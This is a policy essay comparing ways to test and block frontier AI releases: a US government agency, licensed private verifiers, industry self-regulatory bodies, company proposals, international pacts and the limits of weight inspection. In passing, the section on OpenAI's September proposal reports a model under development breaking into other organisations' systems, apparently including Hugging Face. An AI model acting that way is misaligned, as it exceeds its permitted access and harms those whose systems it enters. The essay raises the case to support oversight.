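A government agency is the natural body to block a release because it can have the legal power to do so and can draw on secret intelligence about weapons and attackers. In the United States, it would probably grow out of CAISI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a modest role for the office, which makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons.

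The office's resources are modest too. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the office's operating budget at $15 million. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in January that it could use more (FedScoop, 2026). Representative Jay Obernolte thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year (FedScoop, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). NIST's public description of the office gives no headcount.

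If five developers each released a model every 12 days, as Google recently did, an agency would face about 150 models a year. A budget of $15 million would allow about $100,000 for each, which is less than the salary of one experienced AI researcher. If only one model in ten needed a full review, the agency could spend about $1 million on each of those, but would have nothing left for the rest. The computing for METR's investigation at OpenAI would alone have used two-fifths of that $1 million.

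By the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 models. Its budget was about £66 million a year, more than five times that of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But it depends on developers' cooperation for early access to models and has no power to block a release.

The Institute for Security and Technology expects salaries to limit CAISI more than computing does, because CAISI has to compete with AI companies for the same few experts. Even with more money, it would have to hire people who have worked at those companies, and some would later go back. The usual protections against conflicts of interest are waiting periods between jobs and a ban on evaluating a former employer.

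The agency also has to be independent of politicians. On 26 June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials to ask about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. CAISI has since published assessments of Chinese models, including one of GLM-5.3 that NIST lists in its news. Officials may have good reason to keep some results secret, but a government that publishes findings only about foreign models will struggle to convince people that it is strict with its own companies.

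The administration's secrecy about its voluntary review framework has drawn similar complaints. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI companies were unhappy about it. In September, a coalition letter published by ARI (2026) urged President Trump to release the framework. Secrecy is especially hard on small developers because the large ones were present when officials discussed the framework.

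### Private verifiers under licence

In 2019 Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the law professor Gillian Hadfield proposed a system called regulatory markets. The government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private organisations to check whether developers achieved them. Each developer would have to hire one. The government would inspect these organisations and withdraw the licence of any that did poor work.

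The strongest argument for this arrangement is that verifiers can pay market salaries, specialise and compete to invent better tests, while the government only has to check a handful of them. Amodei considers the arrangement an acceptable alternative to testing by an agency. SB 813, which California's legislature passed in 2026, would create a process for designating these verifiers. OpenAI announced its support for the bill in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), though it would prefer a federal system.

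The main danger is that developers will choose the most lenient verifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. The accord that six companies signed with the White House in September has the same flaw. According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), the companies can apparently pick their own evaluators and don't have to publish the findings.

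An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figure was higher. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors from a common fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories polluted less.

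Randomly assigning verifiers and paying them from a common fund would be easy to copy in AI. Rechecking their work would be harder than it is for pollution, where a second team can measure emissions from the same chimney, because two teams may reasonably disagree about whether a model could help build a weapon. An agency could at least have a second verifier attack the same safeguards and compare how far each verifier got.

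Private verifiers may also be unnecessary for now. The Institute for Security and Technology says governments use outside assessors when they have too many assessments to do themselves. Only about five companies build frontier models, so government testers could start sooner and would be easier to keep independent. The institute accepts that a mix of government and private testers might make sense as the number of models grows. Developers now release new versions every few weeks, so a mix may already make sense.

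### Industry bodies in finance, electricity and nuclear power

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in an essay that a US-led body test frontier models, like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the essay prompted talks between Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The United States has three well-known bodies of this kind, and a government agency can back up each one.

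The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that brokerage firms must join to do business with the public. It writes rules, examines its members, and can fine or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves most of its rules and can overturn its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private AI body with the power to block releases might face the same objection, so the final order to block a release should come from a government agency.

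The electricity industry is the most relevant example for AI companies that favour voluntary rules. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) and its predecessor still had only voluntary standards in August 2003, when a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators found that companies involved had broken several of those standards. In 2005 Congress made the standards enforceable. NERC still drafts them and the industry votes on them, but a federal commission now approves them or sends them back. Companies can be fined more than $1 million a day. The system also covers much of Canada, which shows that such a body can work across a border when governments on both sides support it.

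The nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within a year of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Its teams, which include engineers from other plants, inspect each reactor and give it a confidential grade. The chief executives see how their plants compare, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs. The owners take part because an accident at any reactor would hurt them all. But peer pressure was not enough at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO criticised its management for years, but the problems continued until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty.

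AI companies also have reason to fear a rival's accident, but they compete much more directly than the nuclear operators did. Most American electricity companies at the time had a local monopoly, so they lost little by sharing what they learned. An AI company that shares its safety methods may reveal how its models work.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body that no public agency backs. They hope to launch it by early 2027, according to a report in The Information cited in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The body would reportedly set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Nobody has yet explained how the body would enforce its standards.

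A voluntary industry body could still usefully write standards, which is slow to start and doesn't need legal power. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that banking supervision began as an agreement among the banks before it became law. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the White House accord as a path towards self-regulation and in many ways a positive step. But a voluntary body can't stop a company that refuses to join, and rivals who agree to delay products risk breaking competition law. A statute could solve both problems by making membership compulsory and putting the body under public supervision.

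### What Anthropic and OpenAI propose

Anthropic and OpenAI both now want binding federal rules, but they disagree about who should be able to stop a release. In June, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed giving a government agency a way to block or deter dangerous releases. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published the same month, called for a stronger CAISI that would test the most capable models before release but could only recommend changes. OpenAI's September proposal builds on the blueprint.

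| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those that use more than 10^25 operations to train a model, and have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | A handful of well-resourced developers of the most capable systems |
| Who tests | The developer and an independent evaluator, with government testers possibly taking over later | CAISI before public release, and certified private assessors periodically |
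| Who can block a release | An agency, perhaps only through a court | The developer alone |
| State laws | Stay unless a federal law is at least as strict as Anthropic's toughest proposals | Give way to a complete federal law on the same risks |

Anthropic proposes giving evaluators the unredacted risk report, access to the developer's most capable models and the right to publish their disagreements. To stop companies from choosing a lenient evaluator, it suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, which is similar to what worked in Gujarat.

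Anthropic is less definite about blocking releases and offers options. An agency could act if a developer skipped a required report, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access, or if the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could then seek fines, a ban on new releases until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse, a law might require the agency to go to court, or bar it from acting on its own view of the risk. The second restriction would have ruled out an order like the one against Fable unless an evaluator had first found a serious danger.

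That limit would make political abuse harder, but the agency could do nothing if the evaluator missed something that intelligence officials knew about. Anthropic also suggests a temporary order that lapses unless a judge confirms it, which seems a better safeguard.

OpenAI's blueprint has a different gap, since it lets the developer go ahead if CAISI doesn't finish a test by a legal deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests a short extension instead. It also objects that publishing a warning doesn't prevent a catastrophe and that liability can't undo the harm.

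In OpenAI's more urgent September proposal, Lehane asks Congress to pass mandatory rules before it adjourns. He also wants shared standards for when development itself should slow or stop. Companies would have to monitor models for misbehaviour and promptly notify other organisations when a model under development breaks into their systems. Hugging Face would have benefited from such a notice in July. But Lehane still doesn't propose giving an agency power over releases, so a company could release a model despite the testers' objections.

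### Would the companies write rules to suit themselves?

Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, observes that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. Some evidence supports this. CSIS finds that the strictest state proposals on frontier AI failed, while the more modest ones that became law matched what the industry already did. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that OpenAI objected to the bill's AI provisions and recommended annual outside audits like those in Illinois.

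Both proposals exempt small developers, so the usual version of the charge, that incumbents want expensive rules to keep out small competitors, doesn't fit them very well. A growing company would still have to pay for audits and tests once it reached the threshold, which the Institute for Security and Technology calls a tollbooth. But a company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford an audit.

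The more serious worry is who defines the tests. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop its methods with the companies and rely partly on measurements they supply. Even if Congress passed a neutral law, the industry could end up deciding what counts as dangerous. The companies also benefit, less obviously, from their exemptions, because the blueprint concentrates on catastrophic risks and leaves fraud, privacy and other everyday harms to other laws, although those are the harms OpenAI's products are most likely to cause.

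The companies don't always argue for their narrow interest, however. Anthropic asked for a power that could take its own models off the market in the same month that the government did so. Lehane says that because of the recent jump in capabilities, OpenAI now supports some California bills it had not endorsed before. The two companies also disagree, which helps legislators see what the choices are.

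Officials can't write good tests without the companies' knowledge, so making the companies' influence visible is a better protection than excluding them. CAISI could publish its draft methods, invite criticism from people who don't work for developers, and explain each change in writing. It already does some of this. For example, it is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous tasks.

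### Agreements between countries

A national agency can't stop a developer in another country from publishing model weights. The strongest argument for an international body is that it could in principle regulate every developer, but the countries that matter most have not agreed to one.

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. The United States and China, where most frontier models come from, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

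LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft signed the Dumfries House Principles in December. These ten principles for responsible development came out of a meeting that King Charles III hosted in Scotland. Companies can sign several such documents without changing a release, unless someone checks what they do afterwards.

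Stan reports that in September, 21 countries and the European Union asked for international oversight of frontier AI. On 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, November 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*).

A year would be very fast. The International Atomic Energy Agency came into being in July 1957, more than three years after President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953. The United States also seems reluctant, since NIST lists guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology among CAISI's duties. A framework without the United States and China could still help other countries share tests and warnings, but it couldn't control the releases that worry them most.

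### Why software is hard to inspect

Guterres's independent oversight would need a way to check that countries and companies were keeping their promises. Nuclear inspectors check a country's accounts of its nuclear material and also swab surfaces, because enriching uranium leaves tiny particles that can reveal the work years later. Model weights leave no such trace, and a trillion of them, stored at one byte each, fit on a one-terabyte drive the size of a wallet. Inspectors who found one copy could not tell how many others existed.

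Inspectors could check that a data centre is running the same model that a developer declared and tested. After testing, the developer would register the model's hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single weight. Inspectors could later compare it with the hash of the model in the data centre. But fine-tuning also changes the hash, and inspectors couldn't tell from the new hash whether the change was harmless. They also couldn't use hashes to find models that nobody had declared.

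Nuclear inspectors have missed undeclared activity too. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s, partly at a site that inspectors visited regularly, and they discovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. A secret AI project could be harder to find, because the same chips can train a dangerous model, forecast the weather or serve ordinary customers.

Inspections also create a security risk. A nuclear inspector can't carry off a plant's uranium, but someone with access to a model's weights might steal them, and even a short visit could reveal valuable training methods. Countries would worry about spies among the inspectors. Keeping the weights on the developer's computers during testing would reduce the risk of theft, but inspectors would then have to trust the developer's equipment.

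Large data centres are easier to inspect than software because inspectors could count the chips and ask what they were being used for. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors into missile sites, which suggests that rivals can accept intrusive checks when both benefit. Counting chips would help enforce a limit on training, but not a rule on publishing weights.

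Countries can cooperate on testing without solving these problems. Government testing bodies already belong to a network that CAISI founded in 2024, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* reports that they have agreed on some practices for automated evaluations. If members accepted each other's results, a developer would face one demanding test instead of several, and a small country could rely on British or American testers. Each government would still need its own law to act on a bad result.
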